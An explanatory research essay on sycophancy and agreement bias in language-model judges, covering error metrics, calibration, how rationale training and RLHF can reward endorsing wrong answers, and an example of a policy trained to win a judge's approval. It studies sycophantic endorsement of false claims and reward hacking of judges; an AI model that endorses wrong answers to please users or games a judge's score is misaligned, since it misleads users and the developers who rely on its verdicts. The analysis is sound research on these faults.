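# Sycophancy in language-model judges: fluent rationales, agreement and calibrated verdicts

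## Judges, rationales, sycophancy and calibration

A language-model judge is a language model that reads a question and one or more answers and gives a verdict, such as valid or invalid, or a score out of ten. Most judges write a *rationale*, which explains the verdict or works toward it. Developers use judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and many tasks have no answer key that a simple program could check answers against. A judge can endorse a wrong answer that the same model would not have given if it had worked on the problem without seeing that answer, and this kind of mistake has drawn particular attention.

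*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early systematic study of judges, describes a case in which GPT-4 judged two answers to an arithmetic problem, $115 and $295. The problem was to find the total price of five science-fiction novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 each and two philosophy books at $45 each. In its rationale, GPT-4 correctly calculated the subtotals as $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295 and declared the second answer correct. The right total is $280, which GPT-4 gave when asked the question without the two answers.

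Now put the same case as a probability: how likely is it that $295 is right? A judge that redoes the sum properly should say something close to zero. A judge that can't do the sum should fall back on how often answers of this sort are right, perhaps 60%, and anyone reading that number would know to check. The confident rationale gave no such warning. Asking for a number is no cure by itself, though. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, prints a solution that counts 5, 8 and 28 pictures correctly and then adds them to 31 instead of 41. A judge that wrote no rationale at all gave this solution a score of 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. (The model that wrote the solution was in training to win that judge's approval, so this is a harder case than an ordinary slip.)

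The hypothesis is that training on fluent rationales, and on human preferences between responses, makes judges endorse the *presented answer*, the one they have to assess. Their probabilities would then not match how often the answers are right. This is plausible but only partly tested. The bookstore case fits the hypothesis, but it also fits several other explanations.

### What judges do

*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) lists graders, critics, verifiers and reward models among the roles that judges fill. In a benchmark, a judge grades other models' output, and the developers report the share of answers it accepted or how often one model beat another. To support this use of judges, Zheng and colleagues reported that, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of comparisons in their benchmark, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%.

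The other large use of judges is as a reward signal in reinforcement learning, where a model writes several answers, the judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One project often needs both kinds of judge. The experiments in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) train models against a smaller judge and then grade the results with a larger one. An error matters more in a reward than in a benchmark. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, so training can raise the score by increasing the bias alone. If a judge wrongly accepts some class of answers, training can push the model to produce more of them.

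A judge's tendency to agree is easier to detect when it assesses answers singly than in pairs, because it can then accept every answer instead of having to choose one. In paired comparisons, the characteristic fault is favoring an answer because of its position. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 kept to the same choice only 65% of the time. Comparison can also hide wrong acceptances. In a logic puzzle from the same study, GPT-4 called two wrong answers accurate before picking the clearer one.

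### How a judge is made

In pre-training, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or fragment of one) across a very large body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents an open model at every stage. Its pre-training used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by 100 billion tokens of selected material and another 50 or 100 billion for long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text and has had little training in following requests.

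Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), continues training the model on example prompts and responses, with the same next-token objective as pretraining. For a judge, the example response is typically a rationale that ends in a verdict.

Preference training uses pairs of responses in which one is marked as better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these pairs to train a reward model, which then scores new responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the pairs directly. Some developers add a stage in which a fixed rule checks each output in place of the learned reward (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026).

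Judges have developed in roughly three stages, according to *S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025). The first were prompted chat models, later ones were trained with SFT or DPO on judging tasks, and more recent ones are trained by reinforcement learning on whether the verdict was correct. What the training scores matters more here than the method's name. A *rationale objective* scores the whole written rationale, by its likelihood or by a rater's approval. A *label objective* scores only the verdict, or its probability, against a known label. The hypothesis is that the rationale objective makes judges sycophantic.

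### Four explanations for one wrong acceptance

*Sycophancy* means agreeing with a stance because someone has expressed it rather than because the evidence supports it. *Agreement bias* is a judge's tendency to accept the presented answer more often than its correctness warrants, whatever the cause. Agreement bias can be counted, but attributing it to sycophancy is a claim about its cause. The literature uses these terms more loosely. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) notes that one research team changed its term from "sycophancy" to "agreeableness bias" between two versions of the same preprint.

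A judge can accept a wrong answer for at least four reasons, one of which is deference to the user. Suppose the prompt had included the sentence "I worked this out myself and I think it's $295." If the judge accepts the answer with that sentence and rejects it without, the user's view made the difference. The research reviewed in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) commonly uses such matched prompts, which change the user's stance and keep the task fixed. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) applies the term "sycophancy" only when the user has given a cue. By that standard, the bookstore case is not sycophancy, because nobody in the prompt vouched for $295.

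A shift toward the user's view needs a further control, because a model may move toward any claim in its prompt. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested four frontier models by attributing the same false claim to different sources. The models shifted more when the claim came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party, but they shifted far more often when it came from an apparently credible outside source. Telling them that only a private grader, not the user, would read their answer made little difference. These results suggest that much apparent deference is a general readiness to accept claims, though they may not carry over exactly to judges, because the models were answering questions rather than judging answers. Attribution can also have the opposite effect on judges. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), ratings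 fell by 0.07 to 0.15 points when the same content was attributed to named peers.

An answer can also sway the judge when it isn't attributed to anyone. This effect can be detected by comparing what the model works out alone with what it works out after seeing the answer. GPT-4 showed this pattern when its own sum moved from $280 to $295. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) built finer controls for multiple-choice questions. Before the question, they placed a bare mention ("One of the listed options is B"), an unattributed claim ("The answer is B"), the user's opinion, or a professor's. They then measured the *push*, which is how much the added sentence reduced the original answer's log-probability lead over option B. The answer can flip to B only if the push is at least as large as the lead. A model that seldom flips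 may therefore be hard to move, or it may just have started out very sure. A judge's prompt falls somewhere between the bare mention and the unattributed claim, because it presents an answer without asserting it.

General leniency looks different in the rationale, where the judge's own working still comes to $280 but it accepts $295 anyway. A lenient judge accepts more of everything, right and wrong. The nearest human parallel is what survey researchers call acquiescence, the habit of endorsing an assertion regardless of content. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) borrows the concept from that field. Reversing the question is a good check, because a judge that always agrees will agree both that the answer is right and that it is wrong. *Judging the Judges* (2024) offers a simple model in which the judge applies the criteria correctly with some probability and otherwise says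 "correct" at a fixed rate, whatever the answer. If the probability is 60% and the fixed rate is 90%, the judge accepts 96% of right answers but rejects only 64% of wrong ones.

High acceptance alone doesn't establish leniency. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), a judge with 26 billion parameters passed 95.3% of worked solutions from which the researchers had deleted a required step. But it flagged 29.3% of solutions containing a fabricated fact and only 2.0% of intact ones, so its verdicts did depend on what it read. (Passing a solution whose missing step is easy to infer is also defensible.)

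The simplest explanation for a judge accepting a wrong answer is that it cannot find the error. If so, the model should also fail when it tries the problem alone, and a correct reference answer should correct its verdict. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge on ten math questions, with the answers shown in both orders. It called a wrong answer correct in 14 of 20 trials. When they had GPT-4 solve each question alone first and added its solution to the judging prompt, the failures fell to 3 of 20. The added solutions were GPT-4's own, so inability can't explain most of the original failures, though twenty trials with a 2023 model are limited evidence. In a larger study by Sun and colleagues, models comparing two answers chose wrongly on 14.9% to 35.2% of the problems they had solved correctly. Some of that may be noise, since a model that solves a problem once can fail the next time.

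### Counting the two kinds of error

The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. The *true negative rate* (TNR) is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show why one needs both. A judge that accepts everything has a TPR of 100% and a TNR of 0%, and it reports a perfect score for any model it grades. In general, if a share θ of the answers is correct, the judge will accept

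$$p = \theta \cdot \mathrm{TPR} + (1-\theta)(1-\mathrm{TNR}).$$

In their example, a judge with a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 70% accepts 42% of the answers from a model that is right 20% of the time, and 84% from a model that is right 90% of the time. The judge overestimates the weak model's accuracy and underestimates the strong one's, and its acceptance rate matches the true rate only when a model is right 75% of the time. Comparing the two rates therefore gives a different assessment of the judge depending on the share of correct answers in the set. When half the answers are correct, the acceptance rate exceeds the true rate by (TPR − TNR)/2, which makes balanced sets convenient for measuring agreement bias.

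Signal-detection theory, which psychologists developed for human observers, turns the two rates into two more informative numbers. It supposes that the judge accepts whenever the evidence for an answer exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, d′, is how well the evidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The criterion, c, is where the threshold lies. With z the inverse of the normal distribution function, the estimators in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) become, for a judge,

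$$d' = z(\mathrm{TPR}) - z(1-\mathrm{TNR}), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(\mathrm{TPR}) + z(1-\mathrm{TNR})\right].$$

A negative c means a judge is lenient, and a low d′ means it fails to spot errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that accuracy alone cannot distinguish these problems, which call for different remedies. The judge in the example above has d′ = 1.81 and c = −0.38, so it leans toward acceptance. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compares a judge of legal answers with human raters, and the counts give a TPR of 85%, a TNR of 97% and c = +0.41, so that judge is strict. Leniency still seems more common, since judges of computer-use agents in *OSReward* (2026) wrongly accepted three times as often as they wrongly rejected.

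Neither number measures the judge's deference to the user or the influence of the presented answer. Each is a change between two conditions, so measuring deference requires testing the judge with and without the user's opinion, and measuring the answer's influence requires testing it with and without the answer in view.

### Calibration

A judge is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the verdicts it holds at 80% confidence are correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes several ways to measure confidence. Researchers can read the probability the model assigns to the tokens of its verdict, ask it to state a number, or look at how much it hedges. These measures can disagree for the same model, so a calibration result means little unless the researchers report which one they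 used.

The usual summary is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). It sorts N verdicts into bins B₁ to B_M by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Ten verdicts from an invented judge show the calculation.

| Answer | Truth | Verdict | Confidence in verdict | Verdict right? |
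|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | accept | 90% | yes |
| 2 | correct | accept | 90% | yes |
| 3 | correct | accept | 90% | yes |
| 4 | correct | accept | 90% | yes |
| 5 | correct | reject | 60% | no |
| 6 | wrong | accept | 90% | no |
| 7 | wrong | accept | 90% | no |
| 8 | wrong | accept | 90% | no |
| 9 | wrong | reject | 60% | yes |
| 10 | wrong | reject | 60% | yes |

The judge is right on six of the ten answers. Its TPR is 80% (four of five) and its TNR is 40% (two of five). It accepts seven answers when only five are correct, which is agreement bias. Of the seven verdicts at 90% confidence, four are right (57%), 33 points below the stated confidence. Of the three at 60%, two are right (67%), 7 points above it. The ECE is 0.7 × 0.33 + 0.3 × 0.07, or 0.25.

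A judge can do well on some of accuracy, calibration and freedom from agreement bias while doing badly on the rest. If the judge in the table kept its verdicts but reported 57% confidence when it accepts and 67% when it rejects, its ECE would drop to zero, but its accuracy would still be 60% and it would still accept seven answers when only five are correct. Its probabilities would imply the right total, because a 57% chance of being correct for each accepted answer and a 33% chance for each rejected one add up to five correct answers. The excess appears only when someone converts the probabilities into yes or no. A judge that gets all ten verdicts right while claiming 60% confidence has perfect accuracy, no agreement bias and an ECE of 0.40. A judge that tosses a coin and reports 50% confidence is calibrated and unbiased over many answers, but its verdicts are useless for telling correct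 answers from incorrect ones.

A judge that accepts every answer can still appear accurate and well calibrated. If nine out of ten answers in a set are correct and the judge accepts all of them at 90% confidence, it scores 90% accuracy and an ECE of zero without catching a single error. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that a model can push ECE toward zero by always predicting the average, and they contrast ECE with proper scoring rules, which reward a forecaster most for reporting its true belief. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, objects that ECE mixes the ability to tell right from wrong with a general tendency toward confidence. If half the answers in the set were wrong, the same judge, still accepting everything at 90% confidence, would have an accuracy of 50% and an ECE of 0.40.

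## What training on written rationales rewards

According to the hypothesis, judges learn to endorse the presented answer because training scores their whole written rationale and not just the verdict. One way to check whether this could happen is to write down the training objective and work out which judge would score best on it. This derivation can show which way training pushes under given assumptions, but it is not evidence of how far any real judge has moved. Numbers without a source are made up for illustration.

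### Building a training set

Developers usually have a stronger model, the teacher, read a question and one or more answers, then write a rationale and a verdict. They may then discard outputs whose verdict contradicts a known label. A smaller model, the student, learns to reproduce the remaining text token by token.

*Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes a judge called Auto-J that was built in roughly this way. GPT-4 compared pairs of answers that people had already compared, and the team discarded its judgment wherever it disagreed with the human preference. The final set had 3,436 pairs. GPT-4 also wrote critiques and ratings of 960 single answers, but the team reports no check of these against human labels. If GPT-4 was lenient, Auto-J could have learned that leniency from them.

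Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Prometheus*, started from the score instead. For each of 20,000 instructions, they had GPT-4 write one answer that deserved a 1, another that deserved a 2, and so on up to 5, each with feedback explaining the score. This gave them 100,000 examples, which they used to train a student, a version of Meta's Llama-2-Chat, to write the feedback first and then the score. Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023), in *JudgeLM*, used GPT-4's grades for 100,000 pairs of answers but trained their student to give the scores before the reasons, so that users can save time by skipping the reasons.

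Singh, Xu and colleagues explain in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2026) that recent training recipes differ mainly in how they handle the teacher's wrong verdicts. SFT trains the student to imitate only the teacher outputs with the right verdict. DPO also uses the outputs with the wrong verdict, as the rejected half of each pair. Reinforcement learning doesn't need the teacher's text, because it rewards the student when its own verdict matches the label.

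Some developers combine these methods. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), open Qwen3 models first learned to imitate a stronger judge's reasoning and final scores, and then earned a reward for matching its scores. Because the stronger judge supplied both the reasoning and the labels, any leniency in its scores would have counted as correct. The judge in *AdaGuard* (2026), which checks text against safety policies, was trained on three versions of each example: one with the verdicts alone, one with reasoning about every policy, and one with reasoning only about the policies that the teacher rated difficult.

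### The verdict's share of the loss

Let x be the question and the presented answer, r₁ to r_T the tokens of the rationale, and v the verdict. Supervised training minimizes the loss

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(r_t \mid x, r_{<t}) \;-\; \log p(v \mid x, r),$$

where p is the probability that the student gives to each token of the training text, based on everything before it. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, describe the same objective as maximizing the probability of the rationale and the answer joined together. A token costs nothing if the student was certain of it, and more the less likely the student thought it. With natural logarithms, the unit of cost is the nat. A token to which the student gave a probability of 37% costs 1 nat.

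Suppose a rationale has 150 tokens, each adding 1 nat to the student's loss on average. A student that can only guess between "valid" and "invalid" gives the right verdict a probability of 50%, which adds another ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Perfect classification would remove those 0.69 nats, or 0.46% of the total loss of 150.69. Predicting the teacher's wording 1% better would remove 1.5 nats, more than twice as much, and the student can easily do that by learning the teacher's favorite phrases and standard closing formula.

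In *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence* (2026), the training texts averaged 1,294 characters with a rationale, perhaps 300 tokens, and 71 characters with only a verdict and its formatting. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) points out that standard SFT weights all tokens equally, although only a few of them determine whether the reasoning is correct.

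Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) make a similar argument in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* about guardrails, which are models that screen users' prompts for harmful requests. They average the loss within each part of the output, such as the reasoning or the label, and then add the averages. In the example above, with equal weights, the rationale would contribute 1 nat and a coin-flip verdict 0.69, so perfect classification would reduce the loss by 41%. For each of two reasoning formats, the new loss did better than the standard one in 17 of 18 comparisons. It also included extra terms, so the reweighting may not account for all of the improvement. The comparisons used F1 scores, which combine misses and false alarms into one number and can't show whether a model favors one verdict.

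### The word that decides

The coin flip at the end is a simplification, because by then the rationale has usually settled the verdict, as "the total should be $280, not $295" does. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, measured this for an open-weight judge that reasons before it gives a verdict on a factual claim. Over 279 responses, the median probability the judge assigned to its verdict was 1.000, and the lowest was 0.99998. Xu concludes that the prose has already fixed the verdict and the verdict token only transcribes it. In training, a token that the student can predict so easily adds almost nothing to the loss, so the student learns almost nothing from it.

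The student chooses its verdict at the first word of the rationale that commits to a side, and the rest of the rationale mostly justifies that choice. Suppose half of the teacher's rationales begin "The answer correctly" and the other half "The answer overlooks." At the third word, the student chooses between "correctly" and "overlooks" after reading only the question and the presented answer. The probability it gives to "correctly" is its real estimate that the answer is right.

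The calculation still holds when the decision moves to an earlier word. By the chain rule of probability, the same loss can be split in a different way:

$$-\log p(r, v \mid x) = -\log p(v \mid x) \;-\; \log p(r \mid x, v).$$

Here p(v | x) is the total probability of all the rationales that would end in verdict v. The first term is the loss from the verdict, wherever in the text it is decided, and the second is the loss from the wording once the verdict is known. A 50/50 verdict still adds 0.69 nats, but the loss now falls on the word in the rationale that reveals the verdict, such as "correctly" or "overlooks."

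When a rationale works the problem out before judging it, the judge commits later. In the bookstore case, GPT-4 committed only at the final sum. A judge can also reverse an early commitment. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* that judges sometimes open with the letter of one answer and then reason their way to the other, on 0 to 5.5% of pairs depending on the judge.

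JudgeLM gives its score before writing any reasons, so a bad rationale can't affect the verdict. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, judges that gave the verdict before the critique produced the best-performing trained models in 12 of 16 settings. One explanation the paper offers is that an inaccurate critique can anchor a weaker judge's verdict.

### The objection from proper scoring

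There is a strong objection to blaming the rationale objective. The likelihood of the whole text is itself a proper score, so it rewards the student most for honest probabilities, including honest probabilities about the verdict. Let q be the distribution of rationales and verdicts in the training data for a given x. The student's expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_q\bigl[-\log p(r, v \mid x)\bigr] = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p).$$

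H(q) measures how unpredictable the teacher's text is, and no student can reduce it. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's distribution is from the training distribution. It is zero when the two are the same and positive otherwise. A student that minimizes the loss must therefore match the training distribution exactly, including how often each verdict occurs.

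Suppose the training texts accept 60% of answers of a certain kind. A student that accepts them with a probability of 60% has an average loss of 0.67 nats on the verdict, while one that accepts them with a probability of 90% has a loss of 0.98. The difference of 0.31 nats is tiny next to the 150 nats of loss on the wording, but nothing offsets it, because with enough data and a large enough model, the student can improve its wording without making its verdicts worse.

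When the loss is summed over tokens, the word that commits to a side contributes as much to each training step as a lone verdict token would, even in a long rationale. The other 149 tokens add their own contributions. They can still interfere with learning the decision, for instance if the model is too small to learn everything at once.

Pre-training is an encouraging precedent because it uses the same next-token loss on much longer texts. Zhu, Xu and colleagues cite several studies which found that pretrained models are well calibrated and that fine-tuning makes them less so. In their own experiments, on tasks other than judging, adding rationales often reduced this harm to calibration. Results on accuracy are mixed. *Critic-CoT* (2024) found that rationales helped critics catch errors, but *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) found that training on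 labels alone worked better.

I think of the objection's force as lying in one distinction that the 0.69-nat calculation hides.

A weak training signal can leave a judge careless, but a careless judge makes mistakes in both directions, wrongly accepting as well as wrongly rejecting. If its mistakes lean toward acceptance, something else must be biasing it.

### What else a bias toward acceptance needs

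If the objection holds, verdicts will match the training distribution, but that distribution may lean toward acceptance. A judge that is perfectly calibrated on its training data can then still be lenient on a set with fewer right answers. Suppose four out of five training verdicts are acceptances, and the judge then meets a set in which half the answers are right. For one of these answers, the evidence favors "wrong" by three to one, so the chance that it is right is 25%. The judge combines this evidence with its learned odds of 4 to 1 in favor of "right", which gives odds of 4 to 3, so it accepts the answer with a probability of 57%.

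When Kim and colleagues prepared training data for a comparison judge from Flask, an existing collection of graded answers, they found the scores extremely skewed toward 5. Balancing the scores reduced the training set from 67,500 responses to 30,000. *LaSeR* (2025), which trains a model to check its own solutions, gives the rarer class more weight, and this reduces the model's bias toward the more common one. But if a judge learns from balanced data that half of all answers are wrong, it will be too strict on a set where most are right.

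A lenient teacher has a similar effect, since a student that imitates it perfectly accepts the same wrong answers. Filtering by label removes the teacher's mistakes but can unbalance the data. Suppose a teacher accepts 95% of right answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers of each kind, the filter keeps 95 acceptances and 70 rejections, so 58% of the remaining verdicts are acceptances. The filter also drops the 30 wrong answers the teacher accepted, which probably have the subtlest errors. Filters remove a substantial share of real data. In *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence*, rationales from two models passed the verdict filter on only 82% and 78% of the examples.

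Developers can avoid losing the hard cases by showing the teacher the right label and asking for a new rationale. *Can Large Language Models Anticipate Behavioral Responses to Social Policies?* (2026) did this for a model that predicts pension enrollment, keeping 88.9% of the teacher's rationales and regenerating the other 11.1% with the true label provided. But a teacher that has been given the label can write "The answer overlooks" without having found an omission. The student has no label when it judges, so it learns to choose a verdict early and then argue for it.

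*JPO* (2026), which presents a method for predicting criminal judgments, reports that the teacher wrote such backward explanations in early experiments. Prompting the teacher to reason forward from the facts improved predictions of the sentence. Islam and colleagues hide the label while their model writes the strongest case for each side and compares the two. Hindsight alone makes a student's guesses shallow but does not make them lenient, so the leniency has to come from whatever the student defaults to when it guesses.

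The student judge may fall back on the habits of the model it started as. Auto-J and Prometheus both began as versions of Llama-2-Chat, which had already gone through preference training, and Auto-J was trained for only 675 update steps. If training stops while the student is still mostly improving its wording, any earlier tendency toward agreement can survive. The proof that verdicts match the training distribution applies to a student that has reached the minimum of the loss, so it gives little information about one whose training stopped earlier.

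Even a well-calibrated student can give one-sided verdicts when it is run at a low temperature. Many judges use greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, or something close to it. *Judging the Judges* used a temperature of 0.1, which raises the odds between two tokens to the tenth power, so a 60% chance of "correctly" becomes 98%. The judge then accepts nearly every answer of that kind, and its rationale does not show the 40% doubt. Sampling many rationales at a higher temperature recovers the doubt. Zhu, Xu and colleagues drew ten per question and used the share that agreed as the model's confidence.

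Greedy decoding can also make a judge accept an answer that it rates as probably wrong. An answer can be wrong in many ways, so the rationales that reject it may begin differently. Suppose a judge gives 40% probability to an opening that accepts the answer, and 25%, 20% and 15% to three openings that reject it. Greedy decoding picks the acceptance, even though the rejections total 60%. Training the judge on rationales from a teacher that opens every rejection with the same words would prevent this.

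### A reward for how the rationale reads

The objection from proper scoring applies to likelihood, but not to scores from a rater, human or model, who reads the finished rationale and judges how good it seems. Suppose such a rater gives 8 points to a fluent endorsement, 9 to a rejection that names a specific error, and 5 to a rejection that names none, because it reads as vague and unhelpful. A judge that is 70% sure the answer is wrong but can't find the error earns 8 points for endorsing the answer and 5 for rejecting it, so it endorses the answer.

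Even if the judge were 99% sure, it would still score 8 for endorsing and 5 for rejecting, because the score never depends on whether the verdict is right. If the judge had a probability s of finding a convincing error after starting a rejection, rejecting would score 9s + 5(1 − s) on average, which exceeds 8 only when s is above 75%.

The result is agreement bias without deference to a user. Suppose the judge finds the error in half of all wrong answers and never finds one in a right answer. Its true positive rate is 100% and its true negative rate is 50%, so on a balanced set it accepts 75% of answers when only 50% are correct.

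A large enough bonus B for a correct verdict can fix this. For the judge that gives the answer a 70% chance of being wrong, the expected score is now 8 + 0.3B for endorsing it and 5 + 0.7B for rejecting it. Rejection scores higher only when B is greater than 7.5, which is almost as much as the 8 points for a fluent endorsement. With a smaller bonus, training still rewards the judge for endorsing an answer it rates as probably wrong.

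The example also depends on the rater checking the errors that the judge reports. If invented errors earned 9 points too, the judge would score best by rejecting everything. Human annotators found that Prometheus, a trained judge, tended to write overly critical feedback, although it was trained by imitation on data with balanced scores, not with a rater's reward.

Some real objectives share features with the example. In *CoRA* (2026), a rater scores how well a rationale supports the model's own answer, without seeing the correct one. This is meant to reduce unsupported confidence, but a coherent defense of $295 could still score well unless the rater redid the sum. Raters also respond to formatting. Four of the five models in *Judging the Judges* strongly preferred an answer with markdown formatting to the same content in plain prose. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*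 (2025) reports that critiques people prefer don't necessarily lead to better revisions. A reward model trained on such ratings could amplify any bias in them.

Training on pairs of rationales doesn't have to reward style, however. In the DPO recipe that Singh and colleagues use, a teacher writes both rationales, and the known verdict determines which one is preferred. The two rationales have much the same style, so the verdict is the main consistent difference between them. *Retrieval is Not Enough* (2025) instead trains a critic to prefer a stronger model's critique to a weaker model's. Those critiques can differ in style as well as accuracy, and may even reach the same verdict, so the critic can improve its score by sounding more like the stronger model without judging any better.

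## How preference training can reward agreement

Preference training optimizes a model for a reward that reflects raters' choices. If raters favor agreement even slightly, training can turn that slight preference into a large change in behavior. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. They study models answering users who hold a false belief, not models acting as judges, but their main theorem covers any behavior that a reward might favor.

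### The tilted policy

Let x be a prompt and y a response. The prompt may convey a stance, either openly ("I think it's $295") or through its framing of a question. The agreement score A(x, y) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how strongly the response endorses that stance, whether or not the stance is true. Most of the paper uses a binary version, where A is 1 for an endorsement and 0 otherwise. A model's sycophancy is its average A over prompts with a false stance. This definition is looser than the one requiring matched prompts, because a model that independently makes the user's mistake also scores 1.

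A *policy* is a model viewed as a probability distribution over responses. RLHF starts from a base policy and looks for one that earns more reward r without moving too far from the base, where the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the distance. The best solution has a simple form:

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z_x(\beta)}.$$

The solution multiplies each response's original probability by a weight that grows with its reward. Z is the average weight under the base policy, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The tilt strength β controls how far the policy can move from the base policy. At β = 0 the policy stays the same, and a large β concentrates it on the responses with the highest reward. Training algorithms only approximate this solution.

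Suppose the base policy endorses a false claim 40% of the time, every endorsement earns 0.5 more reward than every correction, and β is 2. These numbers are invented, as are the others in this section that have no source. Each endorsement then gets e^(2 × 0.5), or about 2.72, times the weight of a correction. Weighted this way, endorsements total 0.4 × 2.72, or 1.09, and corrections stay at 0.6, so the endorsement rate rises to 1.09/1.69, or 64%.

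### The covariance theorem

For any bounded measure g of behavior, the change from the base policy to the tilted one is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\bigl(g,\, e^{\beta r}\bigr)}{Z_x(\beta)}.$$

So a behavior becomes more common exactly when it goes together with high weights among the responses that the base policy already produces. Optimization amplifies a pattern in the reward but does not create one. For a yes-or-no behavior such as endorsement, the right-hand side becomes

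$$\frac{p_1\, p_0\, (m_1 - m_0)}{Z_x(\beta)},$$

where p₁ is the share of base responses that endorse the claim, p₀ is the share that don't, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights in the two groups. In the example, p₁p₀ is 0.24, the weights differ by 1.72, and Z is 1.69. The shift is 0.24, which takes 40% to 64%.

If the base policy endorses the claim only 2% of the time, with the same reward and β, the product p₁p₀ drops to about 0.02 and endorsement rises only to about 5%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that confident knowledge protects a model. When the base policy almost never endorses the claim, training has very few endorsements to amplify.

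This protection is limited because it comes only from the confident policy's much lower starting level. The odds of endorsement grow by the same factor of 2.72 in both cases. At β = 10 the factor is 148, and the confident policy's endorsement climbs from 2% to 75%. The product p₁p₀ is also tiny for a policy that endorses the false claim 98% of the time, but that policy has little room to get worse.

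### Weak optimization, strong optimization and best-of-N

When β is small, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the shift is roughly β times the covariance between endorsement and reward. For a single prompt, this gives the paper's mean-gap condition, which is that weak optimization increases endorsement if endorsements have a higher average reward than corrections. Over many prompts, each gap is weighted by p₁p₀, so the prompts on which the model is about equally likely to endorse or correct count most.

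Average rewards can be a poor guide to the effect of strong optimization, because the exponential gives enormous weight to a few very high rewards. The paper proves this with a construction. For example, suppose every endorsement earns a reward of 1, while nine out of ten corrections earn 0 and the tenth earns 3. Corrections average only 0.3, so the mean gap favors endorsement. Starting from 40%, endorsement rises to 45% at β = 0.5, but falls to 38% at β = 1 and to 11% at β = 2. Endorsement can also rise when its average reward is lower, if a few endorsements earn extremely high rewards.

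Developers can also apply a reward model without further training, by sampling N responses and keeping the one with the highest reward. Let U(y) be the share of base responses whose reward is no higher than that of y. The shift under this best-of-N selection is

$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\bigl(g,\, U^{N-1}\bigr).$$

Only the ranking of the responses matters here. If every endorsement outscores every correction, whether by 0.5 or by 0.005, the best of four responses is an endorsement unless all four are corrections. When 40% of responses are endorsements, all four are corrections 13% of the time, so picking the best raises the endorsement rate to 87%. A base rate of 2% rises to 8%. Real rewards for the two groups overlap, which makes the effect smaller.

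### How raters create the gap

Reward models usually learn from pairs of responses under the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in reward into a probability that raters will prefer one response to the other:

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))}}.$$

A reward difference of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of 62%, so the gap in the example can arise even if raters pick the endorsement over the correction only 62 times out of 100.

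For mixed pairs, which contain one endorsement and one correction, Shapira and colleagues calculate the average log-odds that raters prefer the endorsement. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity, this average equals the mean reward gap between the endorsement and the correction. A positive average then means that weak optimization will increase endorsement.

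Endorsements can win most comparisons with corrections and still have negative average log-odds of winning. Suppose nine out of ten endorsements beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so absurd that it wins only 1% of the time. Endorsements then win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds are −0.09, because a near-certain loss shifts the average much more than a narrow win does.

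Real preferences seldom fit the model exactly, so the paper adds a bound that allows for error. If all the preference probabilities lie between 20% and 80%, and the reward model is off by five percentage points on average, a bias of 0.5 guarantees a reward gap of at least 0.19. If the bias is below about 0.31, the bound doesn't guarantee a positive gap. In one of the paper's counterexamples, where some preferences are far more lopsided than 80%, the bias is +0.32 and the reward gap is −0.07.

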